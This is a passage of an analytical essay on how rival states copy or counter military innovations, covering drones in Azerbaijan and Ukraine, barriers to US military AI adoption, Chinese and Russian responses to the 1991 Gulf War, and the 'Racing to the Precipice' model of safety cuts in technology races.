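In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) also dispute the idea that latecomers can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research. Imperial Germany built battleships comparable to *Dreadnought*, but when they wrote, China had struggled to produce fighters that matched American ones, despite cyber espionage and a global market in components. The Gillis attribute the difference to an exponential increase in the complexity of weapons, which has made their performance harder to reproduce.

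Software is part of that complexity. A modern fighter's software runs to millions of lines of code. In an essay for War on the Rocks, the Gillis use a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines, which would mean 5,900 defects in every million. A spy who steals the blueprints does not gain the engineers' experience of finding and fixing such defects.

Two cases cannot establish a general trend, and the assessment of Chinese fighters dates from 2018. The argument also applies only to copying. A country that cannot build a stealth fighter may still be able to build missiles that destroy the airfields such fighters use, so as weapons become more complex, more rivals should try to counter them rather than copy them.

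### Armed drones after Azerbaijan and Ukraine

Armed drones are cheaper and simpler than fighters or carriers, so they are a useful test of how quickly states copy a weapon they can afford. In the fall of 2020, Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a six-week war over the Nagorno-Karabakh region. Azerbaijan used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones and Israeli attack drones, and published videos of their strikes on Armenian tanks and Russian-made air defenses.

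Orders for the TB2 followed the 2020 war. Poland signed for 24 in May 2021, Morocco received its first that September, and Romania ordered 18 in April 2023. These dates fit a showcase effect, but Qatar and Ukraine had bought the same drone before the war, in 2018 and 2019. Romania's order also came after Ukraine had used its TB2s against Russia, so it cannot be attributed to the 2020 war alone.

None of the three later buyers was a rival of Azerbaijan or Turkey. Poland and Romania are Turkey's NATO allies, and they learned that an affordable drone could destroy the kind of Russian-made equipment they might face. Armenia, which had the most reason to fear Azerbaijan's drones, has since bought Indian air-defense missiles, which can counter them. The three drone purchases are therefore better evidence that the drones' success attracted customers than that it frightened rivals into copying them.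 Buying drones also falls short of adopting them.

Armed drones were already spreading before 2020. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz), which covers 2001 to 2019, counts eighteen countries that had them. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020), written within weeks of the war, lists Azerbaijan among recent users, along with Turkey, Nigeria, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

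*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), by the same three researchers, examines the causes of this spread by tracking which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Security threats explained part of the pattern, and countries that sought prestige were also more likely to pursue the weapon. Democracies and non-democracies did not differ significantly through 2010. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely than democracies to pursue and obtain armed drones, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the export market. A new seller can therefore speed up adoption without a new victory. The data end a year before Azerbaijan's victory, so they can serve only as a baseline for measuring its effect.

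Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict* reports that the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, and that the number of non-state groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from 6 to 91. Both increases coincided with Azerbaijan's war, the first two years of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and growing exports from Turkey and Iran, so the totals cannot show which of these mattered most.

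Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that the fighting in Ukraine has sped up the development and spread of military AI. Development cycles that used to take years now take months. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry Nvidia processors that help them recognize targets in the last phase of flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

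Much of the documented spread of drone technology is between partners. By one estimate, four fifths of the critical electronics in Russia's drones come from China. North Korea has promised as many as 12,000 workers for a Russian drone factory, and Iran has used lessons from Ukraine to improve drones that it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. In these cases, a state gets parts, designs and advice from a partner, which lowers its costs and may matter more than anything it sees on video.

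The evidence about everyone else is thinner. Kempkey and colleagues report that militaries elsewhere moved money into autonomous systems and defenses against drones after drones proved decisive in Ukraine. They are cautious about crediting this investment to any particular war, and their data on Mexican drug cartels show why. Cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly attack drones, but cartel drone attacks had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022.

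### Why will and money were not enough in the United States

Bottlenecks have slowed the adoption of autonomous drones even in the American military, which should be better able than any other to adopt the weapons it wants. Congress appropriated roughly $1 trillion for defense in 2026, and successive administrations have called for faster adoption of drones and AI. Steckler (2026) identifies eight of these bottlenecks in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, drew on his own service and on interviews with officials, companies and Ukrainian soldiers.

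| Bottleneck | One of Steckler's examples |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition software that fits on small devices performs about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions |
| Culture | Army aviators treated drones as accessories to helicopters |
| Bureaucracy | Two separate offices managed the purchase of a single attack drone |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an aging surveillance drone |
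| Industry | Avoiding Chinese parts makes an American drone 100 times more expensive, by one manufacturer's account |
| Testing | A drone helicopter flew a year after its contract, then needed six more years of development and assessment |
| Integration | A warship captain delayed an AI software update during fighting with the Houthis in 2024, unsure about using it in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire |

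The Pentagon's Replicator program ran into several of these obstacles. In 2023 the Biden administration promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline in August 2025, the program had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, attack drones that had struggled in Ukraine and cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Replicator had no budget line of its own and depended on money from the armed services, whose committee chose the aircraft. Units received them without new doctrine on how to use them.

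Having the equipment did not lead to adoption in an earlier case either. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which took longer to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed to combat. The Army still kept the program until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing. An outsider counting drones and reading Army publications would have concluded that adoption was going well.

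The American military can copy a simple weapon quickly. Its LUCAS attack drone is a reverse-engineered version of the Iranian Shahed. According to Steckler, a small company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But the contract came nearly three years after Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukrainian cities in the fall of 2022, so the United States took longer to order the drone than to build and field it.

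Steckler's study shows that alarm and a large budget are not enough to predict adoption. But it covers only the United States, and autonomous drones are among the harder forms of military AI to adopt. Rivals may face different obstacles. Steckler attributes many of the American obstacles to decades of military preeminence, and he describes China as having invested in the mechanisms for spreading technology that the United States struggles with, so his evidence does not show that China would be equally slow.

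Urgency can remove some obstacles. Ukraine's leaders at first resisted small piloted drones because they seemed low-tech, but accepted them when the alternative was losing more territory. Steckler expects a total war would quickly end American budget disputes and much of the bureaucratic delay, while shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips would persist. Another country's victory is a weaker shock than an invasion, so it should remove fewer obstacles.

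### What the theories predict for AI software

Unlike an aircraft carrier, AI targeting software costs almost nothing to copy once written, and companies develop much of the underlying technology for civilian customers. Adoption-capacity theory predicts that such software will spread fast and give its first user only a brief advantage. In 2018, Horowitz singled out Project Maven as relatively easy to adopt, because software that sorts drone video does not threaten the status of pilots or change how a service fights. High computing costs would make adoption harder.

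Many countries would want such software even if no one had won a war with it. Horowitz notes that rich states with small populations, such as Australia and Canada, have trouble recruiting soldiers and would like to replace labor with machines. Autocrats who distrust their own troops have reason to hand some decisions to algorithms. If these countries adopt AI after a visible battlefield success, their older motives could explain much of the adoption.

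Data is harder to copy than code. A program that recognizes one country's missile launchers may miss another's, so each military needs labeled examples of the forces it expects to fight. Steckler reports that in 2024 the manager of the US Army's main AI project described its data as scattered, unlabeled and in "pretty tough shape". The Navy was saving only a tiny fraction of what its warships' sensors recorded. A rival that stole the American software would still have to collect and label its own data, and would need networks to carry it from sensors to headquarters.

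Reorganization is likely to be the slowest part. To let AI coordinate a battle, a military would have to create new specialties, promote people who understand both the software and combat, and perhaps reduce the standing of its current leaders. But CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer* observed in 2023 that Ukrainian volunteers could field useful AI software in weeks, while much of the Pentagon struggled to do so with more time and money. This fits Horowitz's expectation that younger organizations adapt more easily, although the Ukrainians were also fighting for their country's survival.

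Countering AI can also be cheap. American marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees, and both armies in Ukraine use inflatable and plywood decoys. Since copying the software is also inexpensive, a rival can do both. Most countries chose only to counter aircraft carriers, without building their own, because carrier fleets were so expensive.

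A visible battlefield success should therefore have its largest effect on decisions that leaders can make quickly, such as funding a program or buying a license. It should do less to shorten the years needed to collect data and retrain staff. This difference matters for caution because, while a navy must finish building an aircraft carrier before sending it to sea, a headquarters can start using a targeting program long before it is ready, when its data are poor and its officers have not yet learned when to doubt the program.

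## How China, Russia and others responded to the 1991 Gulf War

China's military leaders began studying the Gulf War within days of the ceasefire in February 1991, but did not announce joint regional commands for their army, navy and air force until November 2015. In between, China adopted a new strategy, bought Russian fighters, built up its conventional missiles and rewrote its doctrine. The war influenced some of these changes much more than others. Russian officers understood the war as well as many Western analysts did, but their state was collapsing and could not act on what they had learned.

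### China's new strategy

In early March 1991 the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces, ordered an army-wide study of the war. *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* (Fravel 2018) uses Chinese memoirs, speeches and official histories to reconstruct what followed. Liu Huaqing, a vice chairman of the commission, concluded that new technology was becoming increasingly decisive. In June the party leader, Jiang Zemin, admitted that "we really do lag far behind in weapons and equipment".

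China had already decided to prepare for small wars. In 1985, as the danger of a Soviet invasion receded, it took the army off its wartime footing, and in December 1988 the commission adopted a strategy for "local wars" on China's borders. The strategy did not describe how such wars would be fought or what forces China would need, and the Gulf War provided that detail. Liu concluded that "our past considerations were correct, but a new situation has occurred".

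The General Staff recommended a review of strategy in 1991 and sent the commission a security assessment in January 1992, but the strategy did not change for another year. Fravel attributes the delay to division within the party. In his theory, a foreign war that changes how armies fight gives Chinese officers a reason to revise strategy, but they can do so only when the party's top leaders agree on basic policy and on who is in charge. United leaders leave military affairs to senior officers, who are party members themselves, while divided leaders draw those officers into their struggle.

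After the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the leadership split over whether Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms had caused the unrest. The army focused on proving its loyalty. Investigators found that 111 officers had breached discipline, and the army court-martialed 21. Two brothers allied with Deng, Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing, reshuffled the army's personnel and angered many professional commanders. Deng won the argument over reform in 1992, and at the party congress that October both brothers lost their military posts.

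The new strategy then took only three months. A working group set out to determine whom China would fight, where, in what kind of war, and how. Its leader, Zhang Wannian, proposed that China build "fists" (mobile naval, air and missile units that could reach a crisis quickly) and "assassin's maces" (advanced weapons for subduing an enemy). On January 13, 1993, Jiang told the commission to prepare to win local wars under "high-technology conditions". He named preventing Taiwan's independence as the focus.

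Fravel finds the same pattern after the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, in which tanks and antitank missiles destroyed forces at a speed that alarmed Chinese officers. From 1974, General Su Yu argued that China could no longer risk luring a Soviet invasion deep into the country. China dropped that plan in September 1980, after Deng had pushed aside Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng. In both cases, a foreign war gave China a reason to change its strategy, but domestic politics largely determined when it did. China adopted its post-Gulf War strategy 22 months after the ceasefire, and more than 19 of those months passed before the party congress ended the dispute among top leaders.

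China has made only three major changes of strategy since 1949, in 1956, 1980 and 1993, so the theory rests on few cases. Historians can also usually find a recent war to explain a new strategy. The evidence for 1993 is stronger because, almost two years before that change, the General Staff linked the Gulf War to a change of strategy in writing.

The case gives less support to the idea that fear drives imitation, because in 1993 Chinese leaders thought their regional security was the "best ever". Fravel argues that a poor country trying to modernize has good reason to study other states' wars even when nobody threatens it, because it cannot afford to buy the wrong weapons. He also explains only why states decide to reform, which is easier than carrying the reforms out.

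### The fighters China was already buying

China's best-known purchase of the period was the Su-27, a Soviet fighter comparable to the American F-15. The purchase can be read as a reaction to the war. In the Los Angeles Times' *China Seeks Russian Weapons* (1992), a Chinese source said that after the war the country's leaders "pushed very hard to modernize". Liu's *China-US rivalry* (2021) reported that observers called the war a "psychological nuclear attack" on China.

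China's talks with Moscow about buying combat aircraft began before the Gulf War. According to *China's Arms Acquisitions from Abroad*, a 1995 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Liu Huaqing opened the talks in Moscow in June 1990, two months before Iraq invaded Kuwait. He initially discussed the MiG-29 and the Su-24. By October, three months before the bombing of Iraq began, China's interest had moved to the Su-27, which had a longer range and better electronics.

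The sources disagree about when the two sides closed the fighter deal. SIPRI believed they closed it in May 1991, when the Soviet defense minister visited Beijing. The Los Angeles Times reported that talks began in May 1990 and were completed in March 1992, after delays caused by the failed coup in Moscow. In either case, the war could have made China more eager to sign or willing to pay more, but it did not start the negotiations or determine which fighter China wanted.

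China had other reasons to buy. Its own new fighter, the F-8II, had failed to match contemporary Western and Russian aircraft, according to SIPRI's *Russian Arms Transfers to East Asia in the 1990s*. China had hired the American company Grumman to modernize its F-8s in a $550 million program called Peace Pearl, but Washington froze military transfers after Tiananmen. China canceled the program in the spring of 1990, officially complaining about the price. A source quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1990) called the episode "China learning about the American defense industry and its cost overruns". Relations with Moscow had also recovered, and Soviet factories needed customers so badly that they sold at what analysts called fire-sale prices and accepted consumer goods for much of the payment.

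Delivery figures are a misleading guide to how the Gulf War affected Chinese demand for weapons from Moscow. SIPRI estimates that the volume of major weapons delivered, in constant 1990 dollars, rose from $125 million in 1991 to $1.09 billion in 1992. But the Su-27s that arrived in 1992 came from talks held in 1990, before the war, and China had also ordered transport helicopters and heavy transport planes in 1990. Deliveries fell to zero in 1994, when China still wanted a second batch of Su-27s but the two governments were arguing over how much of the price it should pay in hard currency.

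China's defense budget does not show a clear break either. It grew by 12.4 percent in 1989 and 17.9 percent in 1990, before the war, and then by 12.5, 13.8 and 14.8 percent in the next three years. Inflation canceled much of the growth, and many analysts believed that actual spending was several times the official figure. The budget figures are too unreliable to rule out an effect of the war, but they provide no evidence of one.

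Of China's purchases, the S-300, an air-defense missile system similar in purpose to the American Patriot, best fits the lessons of 1991. China had no comparable system of its own. It received its first S-300s in October 1992, the year after American aircraft defeated Iraq's Soviet-made air defenses. The timing suggests a link to the war, though China's old air defenses would have been a good reason to buy the system in any year.

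Whatever China's reasons for buying, its purchases did not amount to adopting precision strike. Four years after the war, *China's Air Force Enters the 21st Century* (Allen, Krümel and Pollack, 1995) found that the air force had no precision-guided weapons and that its fighters could fly only once every four or five days. Its 26 Su-27s had to return to their Russian factory for any major overhaul. The RAND researchers expected further purchases to be incremental and the air force to fall further behind most of its potential rivals over the next decade.

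### Missiles, Taiwan and joint command

China developed precision strike largely through its missile force, then called the Second Artillery. The political scientist Robert Farley, in The National Interest's *What Scares China's Military* (2014), credits the Gulf War with encouraging China to move this force from nuclear deterrence toward long-range conventional strikes. Ballistic missiles let China both copy American precision strike and counter it, because China could hit distant targets, including American airfields, without an air force that could fight its way to them.

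In the 1980s China was already developing the DF-15, a short-range ballistic missile that can carry a conventional warhead. In 1995 and 1996 it fired DF-15s into the sea near Taiwan to intimidate the island's voters and leaders. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area in March 1996. That deployment gave China a much more direct reason than anything in Iraq to build missiles that could keep American forces away.

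Taiwan also helps explain the next aircraft deal. In early 1996 Russia agreed to sell China more Su-27s and to let it build the fighter under license. The Los Angeles Times' *Russians Confirm Aircraft Deal With China* connected the timing to growing tension with Taiwan. Velovich, reporting from Moscow for the aviation press, noted that Taiwan was about to receive 150 American F-16s and 60 French Mirage 2000s. China wanted aircraft to match them. The deal had to wait until Russia and China settled their payment dispute in late 1995.

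Reorganizing took much longer than buying equipment. The General Staff issued a new training program for the army in December 1995. Two rounds of cuts, in 1997 and 2003, removed a total of 700,000 troops, and the ground forces lost proportionally more than the navy or air force. In January 1999 the commission issued new doctrine built around joint operations, in which the services fight under a common plan, as the American-led coalition had done in Iraq eight years earlier.

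Two months later NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and in May American aircraft mistakenly hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. According to Fravel, China's assessments of that war and of the 2003 invasion of Iraq led China to revise its strategy in 2004, with more emphasis on information networks and on integrating the services. The army began drafting new combat regulations to match, but never issued them.

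In December 2013 China's new leader, Xi Jinping, said that problems with joint command had "not been fundamentally resolved". The reforms he announced in November 2015 replaced seven military regions with five theater commands and cut another 300,000 troops. Fravel sees no shift in warfare between 2004 and 2014 that would account for this timing, and he thinks China revised its strategy in 2014 mainly to justify the reforms. The Gulf War helps explain why China wanted joint command, but not why the reforms came in 2015 rather than 2000.

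### Moscow understood and could not act

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff in the early 1980s, was among the officers who had predicted a technological revolution in warfare. *Oz Revisited* (Felker 1994) concludes that Moscow treated the Gulf War as confirmation of his theory. Soviet doctrine had always stressed the opening period of a war, when each side mobilizes and tries to gain an early advantage. After the Gulf War, Felker writes, Russian analysts thought this period might be the only one, because conventional weapons could now decide the outcome at the start.

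The best contemporary study of Moscow's reaction is Lambeth's *Desert Storm and Its Meaning* (1992), a RAND report for the U.S. Air Force. Because Iraq had bought Soviet weapons and learned Soviet methods, Lambeth considered the air campaign close to "a laboratory test of the American and Soviet ways of war", at least where coalition aircraft met Iraqi air defenses. Russian analysts publicly concluded that airpower had become decisive, that Soviet-style air defenses had serious weaknesses, and that tanks could not survive when the enemy controlled the air. Few would say that Soviet forces might have done as badly as Iraq's. Lambeth suspected that many privately thought so, but this was informed guesswork.

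Marshall-Hasdell, in *Russian Military Perceptions of the Gulf War Air Campaign*, describes one skeptic, the air force general A. Malyukov, who thought guided weapons would matter less between evenly matched opponents. Other commanders pointed out that at most 15 percent of Iraq's equipment was modern. The skeptics had a reputation to protect, but later American audits of the 1991 war gave some support to their caution about drawing lessons from one-sided wars.

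Officers on both sides of the debate also wanted money. The head of Russia's coastal forces argued that American cruise missiles showed the need to modernize his own branch. Marshall-Hasdell leaves open whether such statements were serious analysis or posturing for a larger budget.

The Soviet Union broke up soon after studying the war. Lambeth interviewed the air force commander, Pyotr Deinekin, in Moscow on December 21, 1991, while the leaders of the Soviet republics were meeting elsewhere to dissolve the country. The high command had to secure the nuclear arsenal, look after its troops and keep the arms factories open. Lambeth predicted that Russia would not spend heavily on any lesson from the Gulf for some time.

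By May 1992, Russia had produced a draft doctrine that emphasized guided weapons, mobility and better command networks. But as the budget shrank, planners protected research at the expense of procurement, hoping to build the weapons quickly if a war approached. Felker judged the doctrine unrealistic.

Russia carried out large-scale military reform after its own war with Georgia. It defeated Georgia in five days in August 2008, but it lost several aircraft and struggled to coordinate its ground and air forces. That October the defense minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, announced that Russia would cut its officer corps and replace most of its divisions with smaller brigades. In 2010 Russia grouped its forces under four regional joint commands. In 2015 Russian warships in the Caspian Sea fired cruise missiles at targets in Syria, an attack much like the American Tomahawk strikes of 1991.

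In 1991 Russia already had the theory and closely understood what the coalition had done, but it lacked oil revenue, a functioning government and an embarrassing experience of its own. By 2008 it had all three, and it had watched several more American campaigns. Adoption-capacity theory fits this delay well.

### Weaker states and an American ally

The Hoover Institution writes in a short history of the war that American precision weapons convinced most countries they could not compete in conventional warfare, and that these countries turned to ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons. This plausibly describes their motives, but it is harder to show that the war started any particular program. Iran acquired its first ballistic missiles in the 1980s, during its war with Iraq. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, the source of its plutonium, began operating in 1986, and the country had been digging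 military tunnels since the Korean War. The Gulf War may have made both governments value these programs more.

Concealment and dispersal are cheaper, and Iraq used both during the war. According to the Hoover Institution, Iraq preserved 60 percent of its armored vehicles by hiding them or parking them among civilians. Yugoslav forces camouflaged their tanks in Kosovo in 1999. Fravel observes that a state vulnerable to air strikes might have learned more from that camouflage than from the performance of the American bombers.

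France, as an ally, wanted to be more useful alongside the United States and less dependent on it. During the war, its president had chosen not to send conscripts to the Gulf, which limited the size of the French force, and its commanders had depended heavily on American intelligence. In June 1992 France created a joint military intelligence directorate and a joint special operations command. In 1996 President Jacques Chirac announced the end of conscription, though the end of the Cold War had also removed the main reason for keeping a mass army.

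### The lags

The table gives the main dates and the time from the ceasefire of February 28, 1991, to each. These lags don't show that the war caused what followed.

| Change | Date | Time after the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| China orders a study of the war | March 1991 | Days |
| Jiang says China lags far behind | June 1991 | About 4 months |
| Russia drafts a new doctrine | May 1992 | 15 months |
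| France creates joint intelligence and special operations bodies | June 1992 | 16 months |
| China receives its first Su-27s | 1992 | About a year, after talks that began before the war |
| China adopts its high-technology strategy | January 1993 | 22 months |
| China issues a new army-wide training program | December 1995 | Nearly 5 years |
| China issues joint-operations doctrine | January 1999 | 8 years |
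| Russia forms regional joint commands | 2010 | Nearly 20 years |
| China announces joint theater commands | November 2015 | Nearly 25 years |

China and Russia both began with discussion and adopted joint command last. France did not follow this order, but it created two specialized bodies, which is much easier than putting a whole military under regional joint commanders.

### How much the war caused

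The timing strongly suggests that the Gulf War shaped the content of China's 1993 strategy, but it offers little evidence that the war led China to buy fighters. Before the war, China's strategy for local wars didn't explain how to fight them. China explicitly modeled the 1993 strategy on the Gulf War, which Zhang Zhen, the commission vice chairman who led the process, called "a representative example" of future war. China had taken the decisive steps toward buying the Su-27 fighter before the war.

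States that were not American rivals changed too. France reorganized quickly. The Los Angeles Times reported that several Southeast Asian countries were shopping for new weapons in 1992, usually in the West. Their purchases suggest that China would have bought some of its weapons even without a rivalry with the United States, though not necessarily without the Gulf War.

China's military practice changed more slowly than its leaders' statements about war. By 1993 they were describing high-technology war as the future, but in 1995 their air force had no guided bombs. A foreign analyst judging China by its speeches would have greatly overestimated how fast it was adopting precision strike.

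The Soviet collapse is the most important of the rival explanations. It removed the threat on China's northern border, so Chinese planners could concentrate on Taiwan and the coast, and it left Russian factories badly in need of foreign customers. It also prevented Russia from acting for more than a decade. The sanctions after Tiananmen mainly explain where China bought its weapons. Without the sanctions, China might have bought more American and European technology, as it had tried to do in the 1980s.

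The Taiwan crisis and Kosovo influenced China's later military changes more than the 1991 war did. From 1996 on, Taiwan's arms purchases and the American carriers gave China specific forces to match or deter. Kosovo reinforced the lesson of 1991 when China had more money to act on it. The 1991 war therefore explains only part of China's modernization since then.

As a rough guess, China would have received its Su-27s at about the same time without the Gulf War, but it might have kept its vague 1988 strategy until another war, perhaps Kosovo, provided a model. If so, the Gulf War advanced China's strategy by up to six or seven years and its first modern fighters by a few months at most. The effect on joint command is too uncertain to estimate, because so much else happened in the 25 years before China created it.

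### Did anyone relax testing?

There is no known record of China, Russia or France dropping or postponing a weapons test because of the Gulf War. This is only weak evidence that none did, because China does not publish its test schedules or waivers, and Russia's military records from the 1990s are far from complete. Published sources give more detail on the most likely shortcuts, which are importing weapons, assembling them from kits and copying them.

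Importing a finished fighter saves years of development. Saunders and Wiseman (2011), in *Buy, Build, or Steal*, point out that buyers can usually fly an aircraft before they pay for it, so they run less risk of technical failure than with a new design of their own. The seller has already done most of the development testing, but the buyer still has to train pilots and mechanics and learn to use the aircraft with its own radars and tactics. Saunders and Wiseman estimate that a new unit takes four to five years to become operational after a deal. China could therefore have gained modern fighters sooner by importing them, without lowering its standards. Lowering them would have meant declaring its Su-27 units ready before they had finished this work, and there is no published evidence that China did so.

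China may have bought the S-300 to test it. SIPRI reports that China acquired launchers and about 60 missiles for testing. Other sources describe a larger order of four to six launchers and 100 missiles, which would look more like a purchase for operational use.

China was slow to assemble the Su-27. The 1996 license allowed a factory in Shenyang to build 200, under the name J-11, starting from complete Russian kits. The first two aircraft it assembled and flew were in such poor condition that Russian technicians had to rebuild them. The factory then completed only five aircraft in its first three years of production. By 2002, according to Saunders and Wiseman, it was building them well. The problems with the early aircraft show inexperience, but a government willing to accept bad fighters to get them quickly would probably have built more in those years.

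Copying carries a different risk, because the copier lacks the original designers' experience finding and fixing faults. China violated its agreement with Russia by developing the J-11B, a copy of the Su-27 with largely Chinese parts. Saunders and Wiseman judged that the Chinese engine meant to replace the Russian one took twice as long to reach the same thrust, which could endanger a pilot who had to restart it in flight. When they wrote in 2011, China was still using the imported engine.

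The J-11B is also the clearest example of a check that worked. Chan's *Shenyang fighter jets rejected because of technical problems* reported that China's air force had refused a batch of new aircraft because they vibrated abnormally during pre-delivery checks. Kyodo's *Chinese Military Won't Accept Made-in-China Fighters* put the number at 16, all built in 2009, 18 years after the Gulf War. Both reports relied on the same defense magazine, which cited a Western intelligence source, so they count as one piece of evidence. If the account is accurate, the factory let a serious fault through and the air force caught it.

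China's worst documented lapses in quality control came long before 1991. Between 1958 and 1961, during Mao's Great Leap Forward, a factory put quantity ahead of quality and built many J-6 fighters, copies of the Soviet MiG-19, that were too poorly made to deliver. Standards slipped again during the Cultural Revolution, and by the early 1970s China had to take apart and rebuild hundreds of J-6s. Mao's political campaigns caused much of this damage, with no foreign victory to imitate. Historians eventually learned about these failures despite Chinese secrecy, so they would probably also have learned about a collapse on the same scale in the 1990s, though perhaps not about a few skipped trials.

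A reform in 1998 should have made it harder to field bad weapons. Until then, according to Saunders and Wiseman, the agency between the military and the arms factories let the factories put their own interests first. China then created the General Armaments Department, through which the military itself decided what to buy. Fravel treats this as part of carrying out the 1993 strategy. Control over purchases would make it easier for the military to refuse a faulty aircraft, but there is also little public information about how the department ran its tests.

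Russian commanders saw the war as an argument for more training. Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the Soviet air force during the war, admired coalition aircrews' skill and their ability to fly complex missions at night, and he called Soviet military education outdated. Reformers had been saying this for years, and Marshall-Hasdell concludes that the war revived their debate. But Russian pilots flew less in the 1990s because the air force could not pay for fuel. The reduced training was dangerous, but it resulted from a lack of money rather than a decision to take shortcuts to match the Americans.

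The closest thing to a documented loss of caution concerns Russia's nuclear doctrine. In 1982 the Soviet Union pledged not to use nuclear weapons first. Felker reads Russia's 1992 draft doctrine as moving away from that pledge and implying that Russia might answer conventional strikes on its nuclear forces with nuclear weapons. The Gulf War made such strikes seem a more serious threat by showing how much damage accurate conventional weapons could do. Russia's conventional weakness after the Soviet collapse also encouraged the change, and may well have been enough on its own to cause it. The change loosened a political limit on using weapons Russia already had, and had nothing to do with testing new ones.

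Some Russian analysts responded by calling for new limits on guided weapons. They argued that these weapons could do as much harm as nuclear ones if they hit chemical plants or nuclear power stations, and that governments should control them in a similar way. Marshall-Hasdell suspected that the analysts wanted limits because Russia was behind in developing such weapons and had more to gain from restricting them.

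## Why a revealed lead can make competitors cut safety: models and experiments

Game theory gives reasons to expect that a public victory could make rivals less careful, although the Gulf War offers no documented case of this. The field studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and its models of technology races describe competitors who can move faster by taking less care. When these competitors learn how close they are to each other, they cut safety in some models and become more careful in others.

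### A race in which safety costs points

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) presented the simplest of these models in *Racing to the Precipice*. They designed it for teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but wrote that it also applies to other technology races, especially those where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team is randomly assigned a *capability* between zero and an upper limit called the capability range. It then chooses a level of *safety* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then uses its technology. If its safety is 0.7, the project has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

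A success is worth 1 to the winning team, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A losing team's payoff from a rival's success depends on *enmity*, which ranges from 0 to 1. At 0, a team does not mind who succeeds, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The range of capabilities among teams determines how much skipping precautions improves a team's chance of winning. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. If capabilities range up to 4, the more capable team usually wins, but if they range only up to 0.5, a reckless team can beat any careful one.

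Armstrong and his coauthors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They consider three assumptions about information: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own (*private information*); or they know everyone's (*public information*).

A visible battlefield success resembles a move from private to public information. Before the war, a rival knows roughly how good its own weapons are but has to guess how good the demonstrator's are. Afterwards, it has seen the demonstrator's weapons work.

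### Two teams, before and after

In a case with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 4, a team under private information chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, and chooses complete safety once its capability reaches 2. A strong team takes precautions because it expects to win anyway, but a weak team can win only by taking risks.

The more capable team always wins this race, so a disaster is possible only when both capabilities are below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. In those cases the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster averages 1/3. The overall risk is therefore 1/4 × 1/3, or about 8 percent.

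Under public information, only the gap between the teams matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and chooses a safety of 0.5. The laggard can overtake it by dropping its safety to just under 0.3, which gives the laggard nearly a 30 percent chance of success instead of the nothing it gets if the leader wins. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety to 0.2, because the laggard would then need a safety below zero to overtake it. The leader then wins, with an 80 percent risk of disaster.

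The leader's safety equals the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.2 is very dangerous and a gap of 1 is completely safe. If the two capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 4, the gap is below 1 about 44 percent of the time, and the risk in those cases averages 52 percent. The overall risk is therefore about 23 percent, nearly three times the risk under private information.

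Public information does not raise the risk in every race. Its effect depends on which capabilities it reveals:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if private | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 2.8 | 0% | 80% |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 3.0 and 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 25% | 0% |

On this model, a showcase that reveals a narrow lead should be dangerous, while one that reveals a wide lead should calm both sides. The American lead in 1991 was wide, since China's air force still had no guided bombs four years later. If the model is right, the Gulf War is a poor case in which to look for a race to the bottom on safety.

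The average result also changes with the other assumptions. These figures come from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*:

| Teams | Enmity | Capability range | Nobody's capability known | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, and less enmity makes it safer. In the last row, where enmity is moderate and carelessness can easily outweigh ability, public information is safer than private information. So the model that prompted the worry about too much information supports that worry only in some cases.

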